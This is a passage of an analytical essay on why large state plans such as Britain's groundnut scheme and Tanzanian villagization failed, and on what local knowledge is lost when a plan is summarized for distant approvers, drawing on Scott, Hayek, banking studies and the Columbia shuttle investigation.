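Better information probably would not have saved the scheme. Rainfall data could have moved the first fields away from Kongwa, but the managers would still have had broken tractors, and they would have met either rosette disease at Urambo or a missing port in the south. One historian remarked that if the project had not failed for one reason, it would have failed for several others. Hogendorn and a co-author, who studied it for the United Nations in 1981, thought the basic mistake was overlooking West African farmers, who already grew groundnuts and whom Britain could have paid to grow more at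 much lower cost and risk. An approver who reads a description of one plan will not learn about such an alternative, however much local detail the description contains.

Ministers also kept going after they had better information. The scheme had no pilot stage, and the opposition complained in Hansard (1950) that instructions from the ministry had prevented its managers from switching to one. By late 1948, when officials had advanced only about half of the money, they realized that the world shortage of fats was easing. A year later the Minister of Food told his colleagues that nobody could show that a reduced scheme of 600,000 acres would cover its costs. He recommended it anyway, partly because abandoning the scheme might discourage American investors.

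### Five million people move

After 1951, officials turned some of the cleared land over to African tenants, who farmed small plots under close supervision. More than half of the tenants at Nachingwea left within a year. Tanzania still used these farms as a model after independence, and in 1966 seven of the 23 settlement schemes under its village agency were on old groundnut land.

Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, and the government had too little money to bring a clinic or a water pipe to each one. President Julius Nyerere wanted to bring people together in villages. Pambazuka News' *The village in Mwalimu Nyerere's thought* describes his attitude as pragmatic, since he often justified villages as a way to speed up development and provide schools, health care and water. He also hoped that farmers in villages would adopt modern methods and, in time, farm together. He called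 this rural socialism *ujamaa*, or familyhood.

From 1967 the government mainly encouraged people to move into villages. In November 1973 Nyerere ordered them to, and by 1976 officials had moved about five million people. In some places they burned houses to stop families from going back. The campaign was far less deadly than Soviet collectivization, but many Tanzanians remember it as a time of great suffering.

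Scott writes that officials often chose village sites along main roads, where trucks and administrators could reach them, and paid little attention to the soil. Many families ended up on poor or unfamiliar land. Farmers who had lived beside their crops could no longer guard them against birds, pigs and baboons. Crowding helped cholera and cattle diseases spread. Scott calls the plan to keep the Maasai's herds on fixed ranches a disaster for the pasture and the herders.

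Some of these problems follow from geometry. Suppose 250 families each farm four hectares around a village. If all the surrounding land is good, their fields cover a circle with a radius of 1.8 kilometres, and the average field is 1.2 kilometres from home. If only a quarter of the land is fit to farm in a given year, because the rest is poor, fallow or grazing, the circle must have four times the area. The average field is then 2.4 kilometres away, and a farmer walks almost five kilometres a day to get there and back. An official could measure the distance from each house to the school without learning how far people walk to their fields. Soil quality matters more once people live together, because scattered families can each settle next to a good patch.

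### Were the villages worth it?

Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy* summarizes the harms of villagization that the political scientist Leander Schneider lists in a later book. Moving people disrupted farming and made them lose houses, land and infrastructure, which contributed to a food crisis. It also put more pressure on the land around the villages and helped exhaust the soil. Esselborn adds that Tanzania had to import large amounts of food it could hardly afford. Severe droughts and a sharp rise in the price of oil in these years probably also contributed to the shortage.

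The benefits should show up in services. Tanzania greatly expanded primary schooling in the 1970s, but this was a national policy, so the rise in enrolment can't be used to measure how much the villages contributed. A convincing test would compare districts where officials moved many people with similar districts where they moved few, and would follow both for decades. It would also have to account for people who later moved away. In Kwimba district, in the north, new sub-villages later multiplied around the old *ujamaa* villages as people returned to the land they had come from. Any lasting benefit to them would depend on whether the school was still close enough to use.

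### Ideology or politics?

Scott treats villagization as a case of high modernism. In 2007 Schneider objected that Tanzanian politics explains the coercion better, and the timing supports him. Nyerere had wanted people to live in villages since the early 1960s, for much the same reasons throughout, and for years he insisted that leaders could help people understand their needs only through education and leadership. His belief in planned villages therefore cannot by itself explain why the government turned to force in 1973.

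The end of the Ruvuma Development Association is also hard to explain as high modernism. The association was a group of villages in the south that had taken up communal farming on their own initiative, as Nyerere said he wanted. The ruling party, the only legal one, disbanded it in 1969. That decision makes more sense if party leaders feared losing control of rural life than if they mainly wanted modern villages.

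Scott partly answers Schneider's objection by including politics in his account. He lists an authoritarian state as a separate condition for disaster, and he describes villagization as an attempt to make communities "better objects of political control". High modernism may still better explain the straight rows of houses along the roads. The objection mainly affects Scott's claim about motive. If leaders wanted control for political reasons, a better soil survey might have put the villages on better land, but the government would still have forced people to move there.

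Forcing people to move also deprived the planners of information. While moving was voluntary, a family that knew a site had no water could stay where it was, and officials could have seen from an empty village that something was wrong. After 1973, when moving became compulsory, the villages filled up whether or not the sites were suitable.

Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, argues that Scott and Schneider make the policy look too rigid, citing Scott's remark about control and Schneider's phrase "developmentalist hubris". In Lal's account, relations between villagers and officials kept changing between 1967 and 1975 and did not fit a single pattern of power or resistance. If Lal is right, the figure of five million people combines very different local events, and an explanation that fits one district may not fit another.

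## What kinds of knowledge were missing, and could they have been written down?

Rainfall figures for Kongwa and the skill of farming a particular Tanzanian hillside are both local knowledge, but only the rainfall figures could be written down in a report. This difference matters to someone approving a plan, because an extra page could have supplied missing facts but would not have helped much if the plans mainly lacked skill.

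### Know-how that works in one place

Scott's theory emphasizes skill, and his main illustration is the work-to-rule strike. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy equipment, workers dropped the faster methods they had long since worked out and went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality. But the strike doesn't prove that nobody could describe the faster methods. An engineer who watched the workers for a month might have written down at least some of their shortcuts.

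Scott contrasts mētis with what the Greeks called techne, which people can state as exact rules, teach from a book and apply anywhere. Arithmetic is techne. Mētis suits situations that are similar but never identical, and people acquire it mostly through practice. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general principles of navigation, but near a major port usually hands over to a local pilot, who knows the currents, sandbars and traffic there. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbour.

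Some mētis is easy to write down. According to legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might give the date as 20 May, which could be right for southern Connecticut but too early for Vermont. Oak leaves respond to the warmth of a particular place and year, so Squanto's rule works across temperate North America wherever there are oaks. Scott suspects that even this rule is abridged, since a careful farmer would also have watched for other signs of spring, such as the first mayflies. Bugis sea captains in Indonesia predict tides from the time of day, the day of the lunar month and the monsoon season. They learn the system by word of mouth, but the researcher Gene Ammarell has reconstructed it on paper.

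Scott accepts that science is sometimes better than mētis. Before vaccination, people in India, China and elsewhere protected themselves against smallpox by scratching material from a mild case into the skin. This worked, although nobody knew why, but it killed 1 to 3 percent of the people who tried it. By Scott's figures, vaccination killed only 0.1 percent.

### Knowing without being able to say

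The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi traces this to a difference between attending to something and relying on it. A batter attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and will miss if he looks at the bat instead. Experts likewise rely on many small cues without attending to them, so they may have little to say when a planner asks what they know.

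Polanyi cites experiments in which people saw a series of nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock at those syllables, but gave wrong answers when asked which ones they were.

Researchers can sometimes recover such knowledge by asking better questions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and pieced together the signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers then turned the results into a course for new nurses. This took a lot of work, and a later section discusses whether AI systems can help record local knowledge.

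The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people use the word "tacit" for three different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls them relational, somatic and collective:

- Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realize that anyone needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.
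- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using a language.

Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but people still have to judge when a loaf is too imperfect to accept.

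Collins began with a study of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. They had to spend time with people who had already built one, which made the builders' knowledge look like a mysterious skill. But much of it turned out to be relational knowledge, which went unsaid because the builders didn't know what the newcomers needed to hear.

The street corners of Brasília may be a similar case. Once migrants lived in a city without corners, they could explain clearly what they missed. If a planner had asked them in 1956 what a city should have, they might well have talked about jobs and water and not thought to mention corners.

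### Facts that go out of date

Other knowledge is easy to put into words but hard to use from a distance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The shipper could write down which ships have room, but by the time a central office had collected the lists and issued its orders, many of the ships would have sailed.

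Hayek also argued that such knowledge cannot enter statistics. To count things, a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may affect what someone should do with each item. He concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices could provide this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why it rose. The price is a very short summary that leaves out almost everything, but it works here because buyers need to know only how scarce tin has become.

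China's grain deliveries fit Hayek's argument well. Villagers knew in the autumn of 1959 how much they had harvested, long before the government could verify it. Even a longer plan written in the spring could not have included that year's harvest. Rainfall at Kongwa is different because a record of it would have stayed useful for decades, and the mission could have waited for more data.

### Did Scott just rediscover Hayek?

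In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong praises much of Scott's book but says that its key arguments are Hayek's, and that a casual reader would never learn this from it. The book's index has six entries for Hayek, but the book does not discuss his 1945 essay. DeLong suspects that Scott was afraid of ending up on the side of free-market conservatives, though his argument doesn't depend on that suspicion.

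DeLong's more important objection is to Scott's claim that markets standardize things much as states do, with similar results, which he calls undemonstrated at best. Shoppers buy hard, tasteless tomatoes because they are cheap, and nobody forces them to. DeLong also sees mētis everywhere in large companies, from the flick of the wrist that scans a barcode to an airline pilot's judgement. When a company tries to eliminate such skills, he says, it usually fails, and competitors that value them take its place.

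Scott conceded in a reply to several critics on Cato Unbound (2010) that standardization by markets might bring massive gains, but he maintained that it also loses knowledge. He thought the important question was how much coercion standardization involves. He gave language as an example of a standard that develops with little coercion, since grammarians mostly fail to control how people speak.

In an interview quoted in *Scott versus Hayek* (Farrell 2010), Scott described how Chicago's grain merchants sorted many varieties of grain into two or three grades. This encouraged farmers in the surrounding region to grow a single crop, much as the standard tree encouraged foresters to plant spruce. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), Farrell argues more generally that strangers can trade only if they share standards, and that any standard strips out local knowledge. For example, bank managers used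 to know their borrowers personally, whereas lenders now rely on credit scores. Lenders have lost some valuable knowledge, but many people can now borrow who couldn't before.

DeLong is right that Hayek made the central argument about dispersed knowledge first, and Scott and Farrell are right that markets simplify too. But coercion makes a big difference, since a Tanzanian farmer could not refuse a bad village the way a shopper can refuse a bad tomato. The freedom to refuse gives less protection against slow changes, though. A private landowner who planted spruce could have earned good money for a whole rotation before learning how the second crop would grow.

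### Four kinds of omission

Scott and Hayek both use "local knowledge" for several things that a plan description could handle very differently. It helps to separate four kinds of omission:

- **Unspoken skill:** people can do something but cannot put it into words well enough for a reader to do it.
- **Unrecorded fact:** someone knew the fact or could have found it out, but the plan did not include it.
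- **Interaction:** the plan covered the parts but not what they do in combination.
- **Unknown fact:** nobody knew it when the planners wrote the plan.

Here is one omission from each of the main cases.

| Case | What the plan left out | Kind | Could a longer description have included it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German forests | What repeated crops of spruce would do to the soil | Unknown fact | No |
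| Brasília | Where the construction workers would live | Unrecorded fact | Yes, as a rough estimate |
| Kazakhstan | How moving between pastures kept the herds fed | Interaction | Yes, some Soviet specialists understood it |
| China | That killing sparrows would lead to more insects | Interaction | Yes, scientists had warned Mao |
| Groundnut scheme | How dry Kongwa was | Unrecorded fact | Yes, though imprecisely |
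| Tanzanian villages | How to farm a family's old land | Unspoken skill | Only in part |

Four of these six omissions could have been written down. A different choice of examples might give a different proportion, but this one suggests that unspoken skill explains less of the failures than Scott's emphasis on mētis implies. The most damaging omissions were often ordinary facts that one sentence could have explained to an outsider.

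Some omissions are hard to classify. African farmers at Kongwa left the hard soil alone until the rains. They may never have explained this to a British official, but anyone could see them doing it. This was probably what Collins calls relational knowledge, and the planners could have learned it by asking the farmers before the soil wore out the scheme's ploughs.

Interactions are difficult to include for a different reason. There are too many to describe them all. A plan with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. (The death of the spruces in the Ore Mountains depended on smoke, weather and the choice of species together.) The writer has to choose, and to choose well the writer must already suspect which interactions matter. A longer description will include the effect of sparrows on insects only if someone thinks to ask a biologist.

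A document can still contain useful information about skills and unknown facts. It cannot teach an approver to farm a hillside, but a planner could have written in one sentence that families knew how to farm their own land and would lose much of that advantage if they moved to unfamiliar soil. Hartig could have written that nobody knew what a third crop of spruce would do to the soil, since foresters had no long-term trials before the 1870s.

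### When rules beat experts

Psychologists have tested expert judgement against simple formulas since the 1950s, and the experts have mostly done badly. This casts doubt on the assumption, made so far in this section, that people with local experience are usually right. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. Each study compared experts' own judgement of the evidence with a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and they did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

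In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 early studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas made better predictions in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information available to the experts.

Inconsistency is a large part of the problem. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, then used those weights in a formula to judge new patients. The formulas were a written version of the clinicians' own knowledge, but they almost always did better than the clinicians because they applied it consistently, while people often judge the same facts differently from one time to the next.

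The gap between practitioners' judgment and a formal model is not always large. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared clinicians' and a statistical model's predictions of which patients would stop injuring themselves after treatment. The clinicians were right 63 percent of the time and the model 67 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians did not measurably improve as they treated more patients, and those who felt more confident were no more accurate.

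These results should make planners more cautious about local intuition, but they don't vindicate the plans. The studies concern health and behaviour rather than farming, and the successful formulas were based on many earlier cases with known outcomes. The groundnut mission had no such record to support its average of 850 pounds an acre, because nobody had grown groundnuts by machine at Kongwa. Someone also has to decide what to measure. An equation for infections in newborn babies could not have used the nurses' signs until researchers had got the nurses to describe them.

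A simple rule can also use local observation, as Squanto's does. His rule is as rigid as the almanac's planting date, but it depends on the state of a tree beside the field. For many decisions, it may be best to have local people supply the observations and use a tested rule to combine them.

### A yearly crop and an eighty-year crop

Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides of this dispute. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions very quickly. They agreed that experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuitions are right, and that two conditions must hold before anyone should trust those intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn its regularities, which in practice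 requires prompt and clear feedback.

A farmer who grows the same crop on the same land for forty years meets both conditions fairly well. Each harvest gives feedback within months on decisions such as when to plant. The farmer will also have seen some rare events. If each year independently has a one in seven chance of drought, forty years will include about six droughts on average. At that rate, the church mission's seven years of rainfall records at Kongwa had a 34 percent chance of containing no drought.

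But farmers' judgement is reliable only about what they can learn from harvests. Chinese farmers could see sparrows eating their grain, but not the insects that would have eaten the crops had there been no sparrows, so they could have watched carefully for many years and still been wrong about sparrows. Experience also becomes less useful when conditions change, as when a farmer moves to an unfamiliar village or a collective farm loses half its horses.

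A forester is much worse off. A forty-year career covers half of an eighty-year rotation, so few foresters see the results of their own planting. They get quick feedback on some things, such as whether seedlings survive their first winters. They can also compare stands of different ages that their predecessors planted, but that works only if a young stand today will grow as the old ones did. This has not been true in Central Europe since about 1870, because trees have been growing faster.

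Nobody in 1804 had the experience to say how pure spruce would do over several rotations, and no statistical rule could have predicted it, because there were no results yet to base a rule on. Hartig was confident in pure stands and Cotta later distrusted them, but both views went well beyond what either man could have learned from his own trees.

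## Does summarizing a plan for approval systematically drop such knowledge?

Planners could have written down much of what they left out, such as how dry Kongwa was and what sparrows eat. They may just have been careless, in which case approvers only need to insist on better work. But if summarizing itself tends to remove certain kinds of knowledge, even careful planners will leave that knowledge out. A simple mathematical argument suggests that summarizing does have this effect, though only under some conditions. Studies of banks, aid agencies and civil services provide some evidence for it, as does the investigation of a space shuttle accident.

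### What a short description keeps

Someone who summarizes a plan keeps whatever matters most by the reader's stated criteria. For example, a treasury that asked foresters about timber received figures about timber. This is much like lossy image compression, which permanently discards the detail that viewers are least likely to miss.

People may not question the criteria for a long time. Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, points out that gross domestic product (GDP) has been the main measure of economic progress since the 1940s, although its definition excludes household work and nature. GDP can therefore rise while the natural systems the economy depends on deteriorate. Coyle does not think GDP has been a terrible measure, since people do live better than earlier generations did, but she considers some of the recorded progress illusory.

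A summary can also mislead when the criteria are right. In an invented example, a plan has 20 parts, each worth +4 on its own. Each of the 190 pairs of parts lowers the total by 0.5 because the two parts interfere with each other. The parts add up to +80 and the pairs to −95, so the whole plan is worth −15.

The plan's author has room for ten lines and lists the largest items. Each part is eight times as large as any pair, so all ten lines are gains. If the approver asks for a summary twice as long, the author will add ten more gains, and the plan will look even better. The first cost appears on line 21, and the listed items don't add up to a loss until line 181. The author has followed a sensible rule and told no lies. (A program that ranked items this way would produce the same ten lines, and a later section looks at summaries of AI-made plans.)

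Yet the approver needs only one line, rather than 181, to see the combined effect of the parts on each other. At −95, it would be the largest item in the plan. The losses drop out of the summary because the author ranks them one at a time. But the author can add them up only if someone has estimated them, and often nobody has.

The problem gets worse as plans get bigger, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. With the same values, a plan is worth the most, +18, when it has eight or nine parts. A plan with more than 17 parts does more harm than good, but an approver who sees only the parts will always prefer the bigger plan.

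Interactions can also help. If each pair added 0.5, the plan would be worth +175, and a list of its parts would make it look less than half as good as it is. The homes and businesses on Jane Jacobs's lively streets benefit each other in this way, so a planner who lists the buildings separately may see little reason not to clear such a street. This kind of summary drops both helpful and harmful interactions. It makes a plan look too good only when the plan's costs are spread more thinly than its gains.

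The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes a NASA list of 5,396 individual hazards on the shuttle. Engineers had compiled it component by component, without information on harmful interactions between systems, so managers could not use it effectively to find those interactions. Its length also made it very hard to manage.

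### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Omissions can mislead approvers even if they make plans look worse as often as they make them look better. Suppose each plan has a true value, which the approver cannot see, and a score, which is how good the plan looks in its description. The score equals the true value plus an error, caused by the effects that the description omits. We can set the scale so that the average true value and the average error are both zero. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions (bell curves), then for a plan with a given score:

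expected error = score × σe² / (σv² + σe²)

Here σv is the standard deviation of the plans' true values, and σe is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much the omitted effects differ from plan to plan.

For example, let σv be 10 and σe be 5. The fraction is 25 / 125, or one fifth. If the best-looking plan scores 20, the approver should expect 4 points to be error and the plan to be worth 16. If the descriptions omit more and σe rises to 10, the fraction rises to one half and the plan is worth only 10 on average.

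This happens because a plan can get a high score either by being good or because its description happens to leave out its worst problems. An approver who picks the highest score favours both good plans and incomplete descriptions, so the chosen plan tends to turn out worse than its score suggested. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

If all the descriptions are equally incomplete, the approver should mark every plan down by the same fraction, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the best-looking plan is still the right choice. But suppose one plan scores 20 from a rough sketch with a σe of 10, and another scores 15 from a thorough study with a σe of 5. The first is worth 10 on average and the second 12, so the approver should choose the second. By this reasoning, the Brasília jury should have marked down Costa's sketches more than M. M. M. Roberto's well-researched entry,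 though Costa might have won anyway.

The disappointment will be greater than the formula gives if the omitted effects are mostly costs, as in the example with 20 parts, or if planners with bad plans have more to hide and hide it. An approver who has seen many similar plans turn out badly may already mark them down, which would make the disappointment smaller.

### When an omission makes no difference

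Approvers don't need a fact that would not change their decision. The soil under German spruce may be an example. Suppose a hectare of pure spruce yields 800 cubic metres of wood in its first rotation and 600 in its second, a 25 percent drop, which is in the middle of the range Plochmann reported. Suppose also that a mixed forest on the same land yields 600 both times. The table extends the comparison, assuming that spruce yields keep falling by a quarter each rotation.

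| Rotations completed | Total from pure spruce (m³ per hectare) | Total from mixed forest (m³ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,850 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 2,188 | 2,400 |

Spruce is still ahead after two rotations, or about 160 years, and falls behind only in the fourth. An official who knew about the soil but wanted as much wood as possible would therefore still have planted spruce. The owner could also switch to a mixed forest after the second crop, if the soil had not become too poor for it.

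Storms and beetles could change the decision much sooner. Over two rotations, spruce loses its advantage if they destroy a seventh of it (200 of the 1,400 cubic metres) and none of the mixed forest. If the mixed forest loses 5 percent, the two are level when the spruce loses almost 19 percent.

German spruce lost a sixth of its area in the decade to 2022, so actual losses have been about this size. This is only an indirect test, because owners can sell some of the damaged timber and mixed stands also suffered in those years. But a rotation also includes about seven other decades in which something could go wrong. On these figures, an approver needed a line about shared risk more than one about soil.

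### Parts that barely affect each other

Summaries also work well when the parts of a plan fall into groups that have little effect on each other. The economist Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

We can see why grouping helps by dividing the example's 20 parts into five groups of four. Each pair within a group still subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value, but a pair from different groups now subtracts only 0.01. The 30 pairs within groups subtract 15 in all, and the 160 pairs between groups subtract 1.6, so the whole plan is worth 80 − 15 − 1.6, or +63.4. An author who works out the value of each group, including the pairs inside it, will write five lines of +13. These add up to +65, so the approver sees almost exactly the right value.

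Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed mathematically that when groups of variables in a system are only weakly linked (a "nearly decomposable" system), an observer can study each group in the short run as if the others did not exist. In the long run the links matter, but one figure per group is enough to follow their effects. So a summary covering a few years can leave out the links, but one covering a forest's whole rotation may need them.

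Twenty clinics in twenty towns probably come close to this condition, since a mistake at one does little harm to the others. Neighbouring stands of spruce do not, because beetles spread between them. The author also has to group together the parts that affect each other. If a farm plan covers soil and machinery in separate chapters, and the author summarizes each chapter separately, neither summary will mention that the soil wears out the ploughs.

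A summary can be shorter if its reader can question the author, as the Brasília jurors could have questioned Costa. This works only if the reader thinks of the right question, and a list of the plan's benefits gives little hint of what to ask.

Giving approvers the full record creates other problems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how American officials spent three years changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles. They had to process 700,000 comments, and they wrote a 200-page introduction to a rule that by law needed only a concise general statement. Few people can check a record like that. While deliberating over a technical emissions case, Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An approver who reacts this way to a long document is no better informed than one who reads a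 short summary, and may be worse off.

### Hard and soft information

The calculations so far assume that someone knows the omitted facts and that the approver would believe them, but neither is certain. A loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company for years may be confident that the president is honest and hardworking. The officer can put this in a report, but nobody at head office can check it. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2000) calls this soft information, which only the person who produced it can directly verify. Hard information, such as the income on a tax return, means the same thing to a stranger. Stein has said that his notion of soft information follows Hayek's.

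In Stein's model, soft information may never reach a report, because hierarchies discourage people from gathering it. He imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who works hard to learn which local businesses deserve credit. Someone higher up then decides that prospects are better in Tulsa and moves the money there. The officer's research is wasted, and an officer who expects this will do less of it.

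In an example with invented numbers, the officer has two units of money for two businesses, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good business returns 10 on one unit and 16 on two, while a bad business returns 2 on one unit. Without research, the officer gives each business one unit and earns 12 on average. With research, the officer can put both units into the good business whenever the other is bad, and earns 14 on average, so the research is worth 2. If head office takes the money away half the time, the research is worth only 1.

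Small independent banks avoid this problem, but they cannot move money from a town with few good borrowers to a town with many. Stein also finds that hierarchies can encourage research when information is hard, because officers who can prove their case compete for a bigger share of the money. But he predicts that officers in a hierarchy will put too much effort into writing reports and too little into gathering soft information. If he is right, an approver who demands more documentation may get longer reports from people who have gathered less soft information.

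The model fits a pattern in American banking. Researchers found that when large banks buy small ones, they lend much less to small businesses, and that the loans they stop making would have been profitable on average. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not observe what loan officers knew or reported.

### What distant approvers did with loan files

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer visited each company, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on matters such as the professionalism of its management. The file also contained figures from the company's audited accounts. Some loans needed only the loan officer's approval, but others needed approval from one of four higher levels.

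Approvers at the top three levels relied less on the officer's grades and more on the accounts. When a company's accounts score was higher by a hundredth of a standard deviation, approval at these levels raised its credit limit by about 0.8 percent compared with approval at the lower levels. When the officer's grades were higher by the same amount, approval at the top levels reduced the limit by about 0.7 percent.

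The result held when Liberti and Mian allowed for the characteristics that the bank's rules used to set the level of approval, and when they compared only companies that the same officer had graded. These checks matter because larger and riskier loans tended to go to higher levels, and the grades might simply have been less useful for those loans. The rules fixed the level before the officer gathered any detailed information.

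Distance seems to have mattered more than rank. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and they used the grades about as much as the officers did. Third-level approvers handled 54 companies, 17 of them from their own branch, and they gave the grades much more weight in those 17 cases. Approvers at the higher levels also discounted the grades less if the loan officer had long experience at the bank. Both findings suggest that people can pass on soft information if they know each other well enough.

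The study measures a different loss of information from the one in the omission claim. The bank included the grades in the file, and distant approvers saw them but gave them little weight, perhaps because they didn't know how strict a particular officer was. A conversation might have solved this problem, but adding more grades would not have.

It is also unclear whether the bank lost money as a result. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. They warn that this is weak evidence, because Argentina had a massive economic crisis soon afterwards that could easily have made sound loans go bad. Distant approvers may even have been right to discount the grades, since simple formulas often outperform expert judgement.

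Evidence from other studies of lending is mixed. *Making Sense of Soft Information* found that borrowers were less likely to default when their credit union had more soft information about them. But *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports a randomized trial at a bank that used soft information to lend to small businesses. Giving the bank's credit committees a credit score, which is a very short summary, made the committees more productive and the loans more profitable. Committee members also worked harder when they merely expected to receive a score. So a numerical summary can encourage people to use the other information they have.

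### A three-minute discussion

The Columbia case is closer to plan approval, because managers had to decide whether to act on a short technical briefing. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers had about two weeks to assess the damage before the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one slide with criticism from Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. Its title was reassuring, since it stated that the test data indicated "conservatism". Only the last line revealed that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, while the pieces in the tests had a volume of 3. The engineers were using the model for an object 640 times larger than those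 in its test data. (Later analysis reduced the figure to 400.)

The managers in charge of the mission received even less of this information. Staff shortened the damage briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes, and the managers then got a three-minute version. Other engineers had described their worries in e-mails to colleagues that never reached the managers.

The investigators concluded that information is "inevitably lost" when engineers condense an analysis onto a slide. But the slide did include the most important number; it just didn't clearly state why that number mattered. According to a finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the information available during the mission was enough to determine what the foam had done. Someone knew this, or could have worked it out, while there was still time to act.

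Even so, a better slide might not have been enough. Managers had turned down a request for images of the damage, and the leader of their meetings was in a hurry to conclude that the shuttle was safe. The investigators studied a disaster and did not compare short briefings with long ones, so we can learn from the case how a summary can fail, but not how often this happens.

The same investigation found that a summary statistic at Kennedy Space Center had become almost meaningless. Inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003, or about 0.014 percent. Managers had discouraged them from rejecting contractors' work and told them to help fix problems instead. Problems fixed this way did not count as rejections, and nobody tracked them in an easily accessible database. An official who saw only the rejection rate would have thought the work was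 nearly perfect.

### What discretion is worth

If people at the centre lack local knowledge, organizations should do better when they give people on the spot more discretion. Several studies support this, but they measure the benefits of discretion, not whether information is lost.

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of management in the organizations responsible. Organizations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same pattern in Ghana in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, using data on 45 organizations and more than 3,600 tasks.

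Both results are correlations. Managers may monitor officials more closely because the projects are already in trouble, or give more freedom to officials who are already good at their jobs. Autonomy may also help for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. For example, officials may work harder when their managers trust them, or finish sooner because they don't have to wait for permission.

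Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, offers a sharper test by predicting where discretion should help most. He argues that local judgement is more valuable in unpredictable countries, where a plan soon goes out of date and official structures reveal little about who really makes decisions. He collected ratings of more than 9,000 aid projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He scored each agency's autonomy by how politically secure it was and how willing its managers were to give up control.

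Every agency did worse in less stable countries, but ratings fell less for agencies with more autonomy. The least autonomous agency's expected rating was over half a point lower, on a six-point scale, in a more fragile country such as Nigeria than in a fairly stable one such as Armenia. The most autonomous agency's was about 0.06 points lower. If discretion helped only by making staff happier, it should have helped about as much in Armenia as in Nigeria. But Honig notes that quick reactions also help in unpredictable places, so the result doesn't isolate the value of local knowledge.

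The study covers only nine agencies, and many of the ratings came from the agencies themselves. Honig reduces the bias from self-rating by comparing each agency's projects with its own projects elsewhere, so an agency that always rates itself generously does not distort the result. The pattern also held when he controlled for whether project staff or independent evaluators gave the rating.

Honig also compared two projects in South Africa that aimed to improve local government. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had little autonomy, mainly ran training sessions and counted attendees. Britain's Department for International Development, which had much more autonomy, placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them choose the goals they would report on. The British project worked better, partly because municipal staff could not easily sideline an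 adviser who was always there, but it was not an overwhelming success.

In Honig's work, the South African comparison also comes closest to showing information being lost. The American team had a clear sense that the training was failing, but its targets kept it from changing course. One USAID official described the approach as counting "bums on seats". The attendance figures were accurate, but nobody at headquarters could have told from them that the training wasn't working.

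## Did the schemes fail for lack of knowledge or for lack of restraint?

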